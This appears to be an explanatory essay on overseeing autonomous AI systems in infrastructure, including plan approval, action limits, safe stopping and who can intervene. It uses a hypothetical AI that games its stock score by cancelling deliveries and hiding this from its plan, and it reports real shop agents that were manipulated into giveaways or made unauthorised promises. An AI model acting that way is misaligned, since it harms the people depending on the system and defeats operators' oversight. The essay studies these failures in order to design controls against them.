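Both explanations for the 97% are therefore probably correct. Most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, and people who have approved dozens of them tend to miss the rare dangerous one. Both of Anthropic's posts still recommend that people carefully review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves. Judging by the testers' results, that advice is hard to follow unless such reviews are rare enough to get an operator's full attention.

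### Approving a plan instead of its steps

Grouping decisions into plans is one way to reduce the number of approvals needed. If the distributor's 10,000 decisions belong to 200 plans and each plan takes ten minutes to review, total review time falls from 333 hours to 33, or just over four shifts.

Plan preview is a way of organising this review:

1. The system states the steps it will take before it takes any of them.
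2. A person approves, edits or rejects the statement.
3. A program compares each action with the approved statement and halts the system before any action that doesn't match.

For the transfer, the statement might read: "Move 1,500 units from A to B at 05:00. Keep Thursday's delivery of 1,400 units to A. Return the 1,500 units to A by Sunday."

Suppose the system is actually trying to raise its stock score and plans to cancel Thursday's delivery. If the statement includes the cancellation, the operator can see that warehouse A will be 800 units short. If the statement omits it, the program blocks the cancellation when the system attempts it at 02:30. Either way, the operator can prevent the shortage without working out the system's goal or trusting the statement.

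The program is less useful when the system fails to take an action it committed to. If the 1,500 units are still at warehouse B on Sunday night, the program can raise an alert, but halting the system won't bring them back.

Plan preview works better for solvers and AI agents than for neural network controllers, which have no planned later steps to show. Engineers could simulate the controller over the following days and show the operator the result, but this is a forecast, and the controller could act differently if Tuesday's delivery changed.

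### Plans that nobody can check

A statement such as "rebalance stock ahead of the storm" is easy to approve but too vague to be much use. Moving the stock, leaving it where it is and cancelling Thursday's delivery could all count as rebalancing, so the program could not check the system's actions against it.

Writing a plan at the right level of detail is difficult even for people who do it every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Many drafted plans with the agent before it wrote any code, and they often split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. When a plan left something out, agents misread the goal or overlooked a constraint. But developers couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, or when writing it all down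 would take more effort than the agent saved.

Adding detail eventually causes the opposite problem. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen complains that agents often present plans of more than 50 or 100 lines, and sometimes several hundred, with complete conviction. Most of the plans are fine, but an occasional error may appear somewhere after line 120, and the person approving the plan misses it. This is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but Anthropic's testers did badly under similar conditions, when a long run of acceptable text contained one dangerous item.

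A better statement for the distributor would begin with the plan's consequences, showing the operator how much stock each warehouse will have left, which steps can't be undone and how the plan differs from last night's. The operator could then open the full list of steps if something looks wrong.

### Treating the plan as the work

People tend to rely heavily on a plan once they have one. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers who reviewed an agent's finished work often treated its plan as an accurate guide to what it had done. If the plan looked good, they assumed the code was good too. One developer said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between.

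The developers also rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small enough to finish quickly and check afterwards. Developers couldn't always rely on an agent's explanations, either. One estimated that his agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounded very confident anyway.

This habit is understandable, because checking a plan takes much less time than reading thousands of lines of code. But it is safe only if the agent follows the plan, and the interviews can't establish how often agents do. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 were experienced users, and less experienced ones may find it even harder to notice when an agent departs from its plan.

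A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how well people check plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a trip. The agent, built on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan for each task and then turned each step into an action in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

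| Average result | Neither | Correcting actions | Editing the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct judgements about whether to trust the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks with a correct result | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Trip bookings with a correct result | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The score in the second row is 50% because participants trusted nearly every plan. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 81% to 97% correctly trusted each sound plan, but only 3% to 21% recognised each flawed one. Since half the plans were flawed, a person who approved every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

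Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. It helped with one currency task, where the agent's plan had combined two transactions into one step and the software would carry out only one of them, but the share of correct results rose only from zero to between 10% and 13%. Participants who edited the three sound plans tended to make them worse. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

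For the trip booking, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct actions did significantly better than those who couldn't, although more than three-quarters of their bookings were still wrong. Across the experiment, plans with the highest quality rating led to a correct result only two-thirds of the time.

These figures probably overstate how often a current agent would fail to carry out a sound plan, because models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5-turbo. The results about people may have dated less. However, some flaws, such as putting two actions in one step, mattered only because of how this software processed its plans, and an operator who knew the distributor's system well would have a better chance of spotting them than someone who had just completed a short tutorial.

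The experiment gives the distributor a reason to have a program compare actions with the plan, because people are likely to approve a plausible plan and then assume the system followed it. The program can check 10,000 actions a day without becoming less accurate, but it won't detect an unwise action if the approved plan includes it.

### A plan that passed its check

A system can follow a sound plan exactly and still cause harm if circumstances change between approval and execution. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, warns that even a short delay can cause this failure, and that an agent's information about its surroundings may already be out of date when it acts.

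Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had a large failure of this kind in October 2025, described in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB spreads incoming traffic across a very large number of machines, so AWS had automated the job of keeping their addresses up to date.

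One component, the DNS Planner, regularly produced a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic and the share for each. Three other components, the DNS Enactors, applied the plans. They worked independently in separate locations so that the system would keep running if one failed. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place.

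Late on 19 October, the following happened in AWS's Northern Virginia region:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found that it was newer than the existing one and began applying it to a list of addresses. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
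4. The second Enactor had begun a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the old plan that the first Enactor had just put into effect.

Deleting that plan removed every IP address for DynamoDB's main regional name, so programs that looked up the name could not connect. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

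The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS records as the cause after 50 minutes and restored them at 2:25 am. By then, other services that depended on DynamoDB had problems of their own, and the disruption did not end until 2:20 that afternoon.

Each step was reasonable on its own. The old plan had been legitimate, the Enactor's check was correct at the time, and deleting outdated plans is routine. A person approving the plan at the start would have had no reason to object, however carefully they read it, because it was newer than the plan then in use.

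A second check at the moment of each change would have helped. If the delayed Enactor had compared plan numbers again as it wrote to DynamoDB's address, it would have found a newer plan in place and stopped. A rule against deleting any plan still in use would have kept the old addresses available, which would probably have been much better than having none. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

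Human approval can also go out of date, because it is a check made at one moment. Suppose the distributor's operator approves the transfer at 02:10, when warehouse A holds 5,200 units. The plan includes Thursday's delivery of 1,400, so after the transfer A will have 5,100 units to meet this week's orders for 4,500. At 04:00, another program sends 2,000 of A's units to a third warehouse. If the approved transfer goes ahead at 05:00, A will have only 3,100 units, 1,400 fewer than it needs.

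The system can avoid this by attaching conditions to the approval. The transfer is safe if warehouse A holds at least 4,600 units, because removing 1,500 and adding 1,400 then leaves at least 4,500. The storm must also still be in the forecast, and Thursday's delivery must still be due. The operator approves these conditions along with the steps, and a program checks the conditions again before the trucks leave.

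If that check happens only at 05:00, the program can stop the trucks, but the operator has no time to arrange anything else. An extra check at 04:05 would catch the missing 2,000 units and leave 55 minutes to find another source of stock. The final check would still catch any later changes.

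## Setting limits when the plan is unknown

Conditions attached to an approval apply only to plans that somebody has read. Most of the decisions made by the distributor's system take effect without anyone reading them, so the company also needs limits that hold whatever the system is planning. A program can enforce such limits. For example, it can check whether an order exceeds $2,000 without knowing what the order is for.

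The limit has to be enforced outside the system. If an AI agent is instructed to spend no more than $2,000, it may still overspend because it misreads the instruction or a customer talks it into an exception. A purchasing program that refuses to send larger orders enforces the limit even then. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues for this kind of bounded autonomy in critical infrastructure. It notes that the European Union's AI Act includes built-in constraints that a system cannot override among its oversight measures for high-risk systems.

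### Rate, cap and time to detection

Suppose the distributor lets its system place up to 50 routine orders an hour, each worth at most $2,000, and sends anything larger to a person. If the system starts ordering the wrong things, the most it can spend before anyone notices is

*exposure* = *rate* × *cap* × *time to detection*

If detection takes four hours, the total is 50 × $2,000 × 4 = $400,000. This total is the same whether the system is trying to get a discount, raising its stock score or working from a wrong stock count.

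Halving any of the three factors halves the exposure. The rate is often the easiest to reduce. If the system normally places 12 orders an hour, a limit of 25 would rarely interfere with its work. The time should run until the orders stop, so an operator who notices after four hours and needs another hour to find the right switch raises the exposure to $500,000.

The real loss may be much smaller if suppliers take back some of the goods. It can also be larger, because the price of an action is a poor guide to the harm it does. Cancelling a $300 delivery that a hospital needs today may be far worse than placing an unnecessary $2,000 order, but a cap in dollars would allow the cancellation. The distributor therefore also needs caps in other units, such as cancelled deliveries per night or hours of delay.

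### When small orders add up

A cap on each order does not limit the total. In one week, the system could place 40 orders for gloves at $1,900 each, spend $76,000 and fill the space that other products need. A solver that cannot place one order for $76,000 may split it into 40, with no attempt at evasion, because that is the cheapest schedule that meets every constraint.

A cumulative limit caps the total. If the distributor allows $20,000 per product per week, and the tenth order brings the total to $19,000, the purchasing program rejects the eleventh because it would exceed the limit. Exposure for that product cannot exceed $20,000 in a week, even if nobody notices the problem.

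If the weekly total resets at midnight on Sunday, the system can place ten orders just before midnight and ten just after, spending $38,000 within an hour. A rolling limit, which always counts the previous seven days, prevents this. Gloves in three sizes may have three product codes, so a limit per product could allow $57,000 of gloves a week. The distributor could add limits for each category, supplier and warehouse.

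These cumulative limits only add up actions of the same kind, so they would not catch the transfer and the cancelled delivery that together leave warehouse A 800 units short. Catching that combination requires a limit on projected stock. A system that has used its cumulative allowance by Thursday also can't respond to a real shortage on Friday, so the program should alert an operator well before the limit is reached, perhaps at 80%.

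### Permissions, holds and stages

Narrow permissions remove some actions altogether. The distributor could give its system credentials to order from approved suppliers and move stock between warehouses, but not to cancel deliveries. The score-raising plan then fails at step 5, whatever the system's reasons. But permissions cannot prevent harm from actions the system needs for its job, such as ordering. An agent that can send messages may also get around a missing permission by asking a person or another program to cancel the delivery.

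A hold delays a step that nobody can undo. For example, the system can book the trucks at 02:04, but a separate program does not release them until 05:00. The delay helps only if something happens during it, such as a new stock count, an automatic check or a review by a person. Holds do harm when the goods are urgent. They also miss steps that the company has wrongly classed as reversible. A cancelled delivery looks easy to reinstate, but the supplier may sell the goods to someone else within minutes.

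Staged execution carries out a small part of a plan first. The distributor could send one truck with 250 of the 1,500 units and release the other five trucks when it arrives. If the receiving warehouse has no room, the company finds out after only one wasted trip. However, some harm appears only when the whole plan is carried out. Warehouse A can easily spare 250 units, so the trial would succeed even if losing all 1,500 would leave it short.

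Companies can also introduce a whole system in stages. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends this for AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. The guidance advises operators to try a system on test equipment, then on more realistic equipment that is not in production, and only then in live use. Part of this testing can use a digital twin, a simulation of the real installation. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, describes using one to check an agent's actions before applying them.

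### A second check at Google's data centres

Google combined several of these methods in a system that cools its data centres. From 2016, the software recommended settings and staff decided whether to use them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. The company then gave the software direct control because, according to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), operators had found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

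The controller worked in a five-minute cycle:

1. Software in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence or that broke the operators' safety constraints, and chose those with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The local control system at the data centre checked the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

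The check in step 4 doesn't depend on why the software chose a command, so it can stop a forbidden command whether the cause is a bad prediction, a programming error or a fault in transmission. But it can miss a series of commands that are acceptable individually but harmful together, and it may fail along with the first check if both rely on the same faulty sensor. If each check misses 10% of bad commands, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% get past when both always miss the same commands, which is no better than using one check.

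Google's operators could end AI control at any time and return the site to its ordinary rules. If the controller broke a safety constraint, the system automatically moved to a neutral state, making the transfer gradually to prevent sudden changes.

The controller surprised its operators by learning to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This automation surprise was welcome, and the limits had not depended on anyone predicting it. Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They describe the protections but do not report how often the checks blocked a command or how often operators took over.

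The distributor could fall back on the base-stock rule in the same way. This would stop any harmful plan from continuing, but the rule needs an accurate record of what the system has already done. Suppose the target is 10,000 units, 6,000 are on the shelf and the system has just ordered 4,000. If the rule takes over without a record of that order, it will order another 4,000. Somebody also has to keep the targets up to date during the months when nobody uses them.

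### A scheduling program that people can read

Another way to limit an AI system is to have it write a rule and then run only the rule. Google did this with AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and repeatedly improves programs. One of its programs helps Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Poor assignments waste capacity because a machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if its processor is mostly idle.

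The program gives each machine a score:

*score* = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest score. If a job would use half of each, the score is −3. If it would use half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. An engineer can see from the formula that the program avoids machines where the job would use very different shares of the two resources, and can calculate its choice for any job in advance.

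Google preferred this program to a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning partly because people can read its code, which makes the program easier to predict and debug. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the program had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

The program is also limited to ranking machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

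The distributor could similarly ask an agent to propose a stocking rule, have engineers test it, and run the approved rule at night without the agent. This would make the system's plans much easier to understand. But the rule would use only the inputs in its formula, so it could not react to a news report about a closed road. Many stocking problems may also need more than one line of code.

### What procedures changed in Project Vend

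Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a less restricted system. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of the Claude model, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found products, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost.

Some of Claudius's early limits were only instructions. Willison's post, also titled *Project Vend*, quotes the text that told the agent how many items fitted in the machine, followed by "Do not make orders excessively larger than this." This wording left the agent to decide what counted as excessive.

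In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the offers were more realistic. Claudius also had access to what the shop had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the procedures among its most effective changes, but it made many changes at once and employees had begun to tire of haggling, so the procedures' share of the improvement is unknown.

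Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It was a poor independent check because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

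Claudius could not make payments, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. This prevented unwanted spending, but Claudius could still make unwanted promises. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius started negotiating an hourly wage for a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone. The two agents were also ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The contract covered $260 of onions, so a $2,000 cap would not have blocked it.

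Anthropic later let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the agent. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. A cap on the value of each sale would have to be based on what the shop paid for the item. A cap based on the selling price would not have helped, because a free PlayStation counts as $0.

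Andon Labs then opened a full shop in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, and it has over-ordered, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) indicates. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, adds that Luna bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. Its scheduling errors also closed the shop for several days.

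A weekly spending limit on each category would have interrupted the candle orders without anyone having to work out the reason for them. It would not have kept the shop open, because issuing a bad staff rota involves no spending. Luna's $100,000 budget does not cap the experiment's total cost either, since Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which comes to $270,000 in rent. In September, the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), summarising an SFGATE report.

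A fixed budget worked more neatly in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025 with $100 each, so Anthropic put at most $6,900 into the market. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The budgets limited spending without a person approving the deals, but they could not prevent an agent from selling something its owner would rather have kept.

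### Stopping without doing harm

Enforcing a limit means refusing an action or stopping the system, and a badly timed stop can do more harm than the plan it interrupts. Suppose the distributor's operator presses the off switch at 05:40, when the six trucks are 40 minutes into a two-hour trip. If the switch also cancels their routes, the drivers have no destination. If warehouse A has already deducted the 1,500 units and warehouse B has not yet added them, neither site can promise them to a hospital.

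The right way to stop therefore depends on how far the plan has got.

| Time of the stop | Where the 1,500 units are | Safe way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | On the shelf at A, reserved for B | Cancel the trucks and release the reservation |
| 05:40 | On the road | Finish the trip or return to A, and record the goods at whichever site receives them |
| 07:10 | At B, still on the trucks | Unload, count and record them |

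A safe stopping state for the distributor has to meet several conditions:

- every truck has a destination that is ready to receive it;
- every unit of stock belongs to exactly one site in the records;
- urgent deliveries continue;
- a person or a simple rule has taken over the decisions that cannot wait.

The off switch should usually block new decisions immediately but let movements already under way finish. There are exceptions, such as trucks carrying a recalled product, which should turn round. Engineers need to work out these cases in advance and practise handling them, because an operator has little time to design a procedure during an incident. Stopping the system also does not undo what it has already done. Disconnecting Knight Capital's router sooner would have prevented further trades, but the firm would still have held the shares it had already bought.

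Some infrastructure must respond faster than people can take over by hand. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. They accept full automation there, but only within predefined safety constraints and with a fallback. A grid controller that simply switched off could allow the cascade of failures it was meant to prevent.

CISA and its partner agencies advise infrastructure operators to make sure AI systems can fail without disrupting critical operations. They recommend that operators keep a known good state they can restore, set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing emergency procedures. Operators should also agree with suppliers on when operators can switch off AI features. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over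 manually.

The same guidance recommends limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies let each operator choose the thresholds, which is reasonable given how much a dam differs from a bottling line.

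### How tight is too tight

Tight limits can remove the benefit of autonomy. If every unusual order has to wait for a person, the system will be slowest in a storm, when fast decisions matter most. Under a strict reading of CISA's advice on keeping a person in the loop, Google's cooling controller might also have had to go back to only making recommendations, an arrangement its operators had found too laborious.

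Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they deliberately kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. The controller saved about 30%, compared with around 40% for the earlier recommendations, but the limits may not explain the whole gap because the two figures may cover different sites and periods. Anthropic likewise says that one of the industry's trickiest challenges is designing guardrails that cover unexpected behaviour without holding back a model's economic potential.

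A company can estimate whether a limit is worth its cost. Suppose the distributor considers lowering its system's nightly spending limit from $400,000 to $60,000. Suppose also that a fault would use up the whole allowance once every two years, and that the distributor would recover half the value of the unwanted goods. The lower limit would then save an average of $85,000 a year. But if it also blocked useful orders, at a cost of $500 a night, the distributor would lose $182,500 a year and be better off keeping the higher limit.

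Another option is to detect the fault sooner. At 50 orders an hour and $2,000 an order, detecting it within 36 minutes instead of four hours also reduces the exposure to $60,000, without blocking any orders. Faster detection has costs, including more false alarms, but these may well come to less than $500 a night.

Limits can also vary with the action. The distributor could set loose limits on orders it can cancel for free and strict limits on ordering blood products or cancelling deliveries. It could relax a limit as evidence accumulates, which Google planned to do with its cooling controller. However, a good record under a $2,000 cap is weak evidence of how the system would behave under a $20,000 cap, because the system has never been able to place the larger orders. The distributor should raise the cap in steps and test the larger orders in replays before each increase.

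## Who has the authority, time and skill to intervene

Caps and holds stop some actions automatically, but during an incident somebody still has to raise a cap, release a hold or switch the system off. At 02:30 the distributor may have only one person awake who could do any of this. Whether that person succeeds depends largely on decisions others made months earlier.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for Data & Society, name four conditions for overseeing an AI agent:

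- knowledge: understanding what the system can do, where its limits are and how it fails;
- observation: seeing and interpreting its actions, including the intermediate steps;
- control: being able to direct it, for example by restricting its tools or requiring confirmation;
- timely intervention: pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down its work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three, much as using Wiener's off switch depended on knowing when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done.

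### Who supplies each condition

Passi and Singh divide responsibility between builders, who make the system, and deployers, the organisations that use it. A deployer such as the distributor then has to divide its share of the work internally.

| Condition | Builder | Senior management | Shift manager | Night operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Documents limits and known faults | Pays for training | Checks that staff understand the system | Learns how it usually behaves |
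| Observation | Displays plans and their effects | Buys access to the records | Decides which alerts reach the shift | Reads them |
| Control | Provides working controls | Decides who may use them | Makes sure someone on shift has access | Uses them |
| Timely intervention | Makes stopping quick and safe | Funds enough staff | Keeps the operator free to respond | Acts |

The operator is responsible for one column and depends on the other three. If senior management buys the system without access to its records, the operator can't make up for that by being more careful.

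Authority is simpler to provide than time or skill, but companies can easily get it wrong. In the earlier example of a slow alert, the operator was ready to phone the warehouse at 04:19, 41 minutes before the trucks left. If stopping a transfer also needs the shift manager's approval, and the manager takes 45 minutes to wake up and understand the problem, the operator can't call until 05:04, four minutes after the trucks have left.

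Passi and Singh recommend that deployers specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or contest an output. The distributor could let the operator stop the system alone but require a manager and an engineer to restart it. Unnecessary stops would then cost money, so the manager should review them each month rather than question the operator's judgement at the time of the stop.

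### What the laboratory fieldwork found

Passi and Singh's main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. One task used recordings of fruit flies exposed to a light. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average the results across the group.

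The agent's answers fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first counted the run as a success. When they checked the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all of them, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

He also described an error that is harder to see. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting the numbering can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the resulting graph still looks plausible. A stock system could make the same mistake with dates by treating Thursday's delivery as Wednesday's.

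These cases are good evidence that checking outputs is not enough. They are weaker evidence about timely intervention, because the team examined the records after the agents had run. The researchers could repeat a failed run, but the distributor can't recall stock that a hospital has already used. The researchers were also specialists who knew the right method, whereas a night operator may never have planned a week's stock.

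Passi and Singh argue that the same questions arise wherever organisations delegate discretion to agents. That seems right for knowledge and observation, since an infrastructure operator also needs to know how a system reached a decision. But the fieldwork did not compare organisations that met the four conditions with ones that didn't, so it can't show how many failures the conditions prevent. Passi also worked on the studies by Mitchell and Dhanorkar, so those studies are not fully independent support for this one.

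### Two accounts of meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical account of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, partly in response to the worry that nobody would be responsible for the harm such weapons cause. They set two necessary conditions for such control.

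The first is tracking, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define to mean that the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose the distributor's managers want hospitals to have enough gloves. The system is tracking that reason if it sends more when a hospital's stock runs low, but not if it holds them back because sending them would lower its stock score.

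The other condition is tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the outcome of the system's operations be traceable to at least one human involved in its design or operation. That person must understand both the system and their own responsibility for what it does. The distributor would fail this condition if the engineer who chose the stock score had left and nobody remaining knew how it affected orders.

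*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines the person overseeing a system as effective if and only if four conditions hold. The table applies them to a plausible night at the distributor.

| Requirement | Meaning | The night operator |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Can hold the trucks until 05:00 |
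| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk | Sees the transfer but not the cancellation that will follow |
| Self-control | Can decide on an action and carry it out | Is in the ninth hour of a shift and struggling to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests suitable weight | Earns a bonus for every truck that leaves on time |

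This operator meets only the first requirement. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and an overseer needs only enough knowledge for the job. The gap in this operator's knowledge is serious because they don't know which transfer to stop. A clearer display could help them identify it, but would not remove the bonus.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same night. A system that reliably supplies hospitals, and that an engineer on the day shift fully understands, could satisfy tracking and tracing while the night operator is asleep. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, there would be no effective oversight until the operator woke up. Conversely, an alert and well-informed operator might correct every mistake made by a system that pursues only its stock score. Oversight would then be effective even though the software itself failed the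 tracking condition.

The distributor could therefore use tracking and tracing when it buys or designs a system, and the requirements of Sterz and colleagues when it staffs a shift. Both are harder to apply when operators cannot tell what the system is planning. If nobody knows what the system would do when its score conflicts with a hospital's needs, nobody can say whether it satisfies tracking, and the operator lacks epistemic access.

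### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies people's relationships with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when such a system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could end up in this position.

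At the distributor, an ordinary incident report could blame the operator for a decision they had no time to review. Suppose the system announces 50 decisions at 02:30, each with a ten-minute veto window. One of them cancels a delivery, and hospitals end up 800 units short. The log records that the operator received the announcement and did not object. The report concludes that the operator failed to use the veto, although reading all 50 announcements at two minutes each would have taken 100 minutes. Whoever chose the ten-minute window had more control over the result than the operator did.

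Such a report can be checked against the definition by Sterz and colleagues, under which a person is morally responsible for something only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. The operator formally had a veto but could not have known in time which decision needed it. An operator who read a clear alert and ignored it would have had epistemic access. Several people can also share responsibility, so others may still be to blame even if the operator is excused.

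*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when they have less choice. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI system had disabled all but four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

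Drone overseers with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the researchers found no significant difference among those three groups. In this test, allowing only one action was also the only restriction that improved decisions and made the drone safer, because the AI was always right in the first nine situations.

All the participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Rejecting everything would not have resolved the emergency, and Faas and colleagues think participants probably saw it as a pseudo-choice. A veto that a company offers its operators is also a pseudo-choice if they have no time to read the decisions. However, the experiment measured how participants judged themselves after a simulated crash, and a manager or a court might still blame a person who was offered only one option.

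Sterz and colleagues suggest that holding people to account may make them more attentive, but that people who must file a report after every override may avoid overriding when they can't easily explain their doubts. The distributor could reduce this bias by asking for the same short note whether the operator stops a flagged decision or lets it through.

### Do overrides improve results?

An operator with full authority may still make things worse. The best evidence on stock decisions comes from a US car parts retailer, which let researchers test what happened when its merchants, the staff who decide what the stores stock, overruled software.

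The software forecast demand from local car registrations, weather and sales history, and flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations. The company wanted to know whether the merchants had good reasons.

For each product in the trial, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchant in the other 85%. The trial lasted 12 months, and the main analysis covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. Because the stores were chosen at random, any difference in profit was probably due to the overrides rather than the kind of store.

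Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but the effect varied widely between products. George Mason University reports that overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market. They lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. The average loss is less certain than the gain on new products, because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level in several of the researchers' further checks.

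The researchers attribute this to merchants having information about new products that was unavailable to the software. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealership, so an independent retailer has few sales to learn from. Merchants learn how demand is developing by talking to the manufacturers that supply the dealerships. For older products, the software already had a long sales history.

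In a second experiment at a parts retailer, merchants could intervene earlier, by changing the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to set inventory. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that profitability was on average 4.92% higher than with no human intervention.

| | Overruling removals | Adjusting forecasts |
|---|---|---|
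| What merchants could change | The software's decision | The forecast behind the decision |
| Products analysed | 4,397 | 17,476 |
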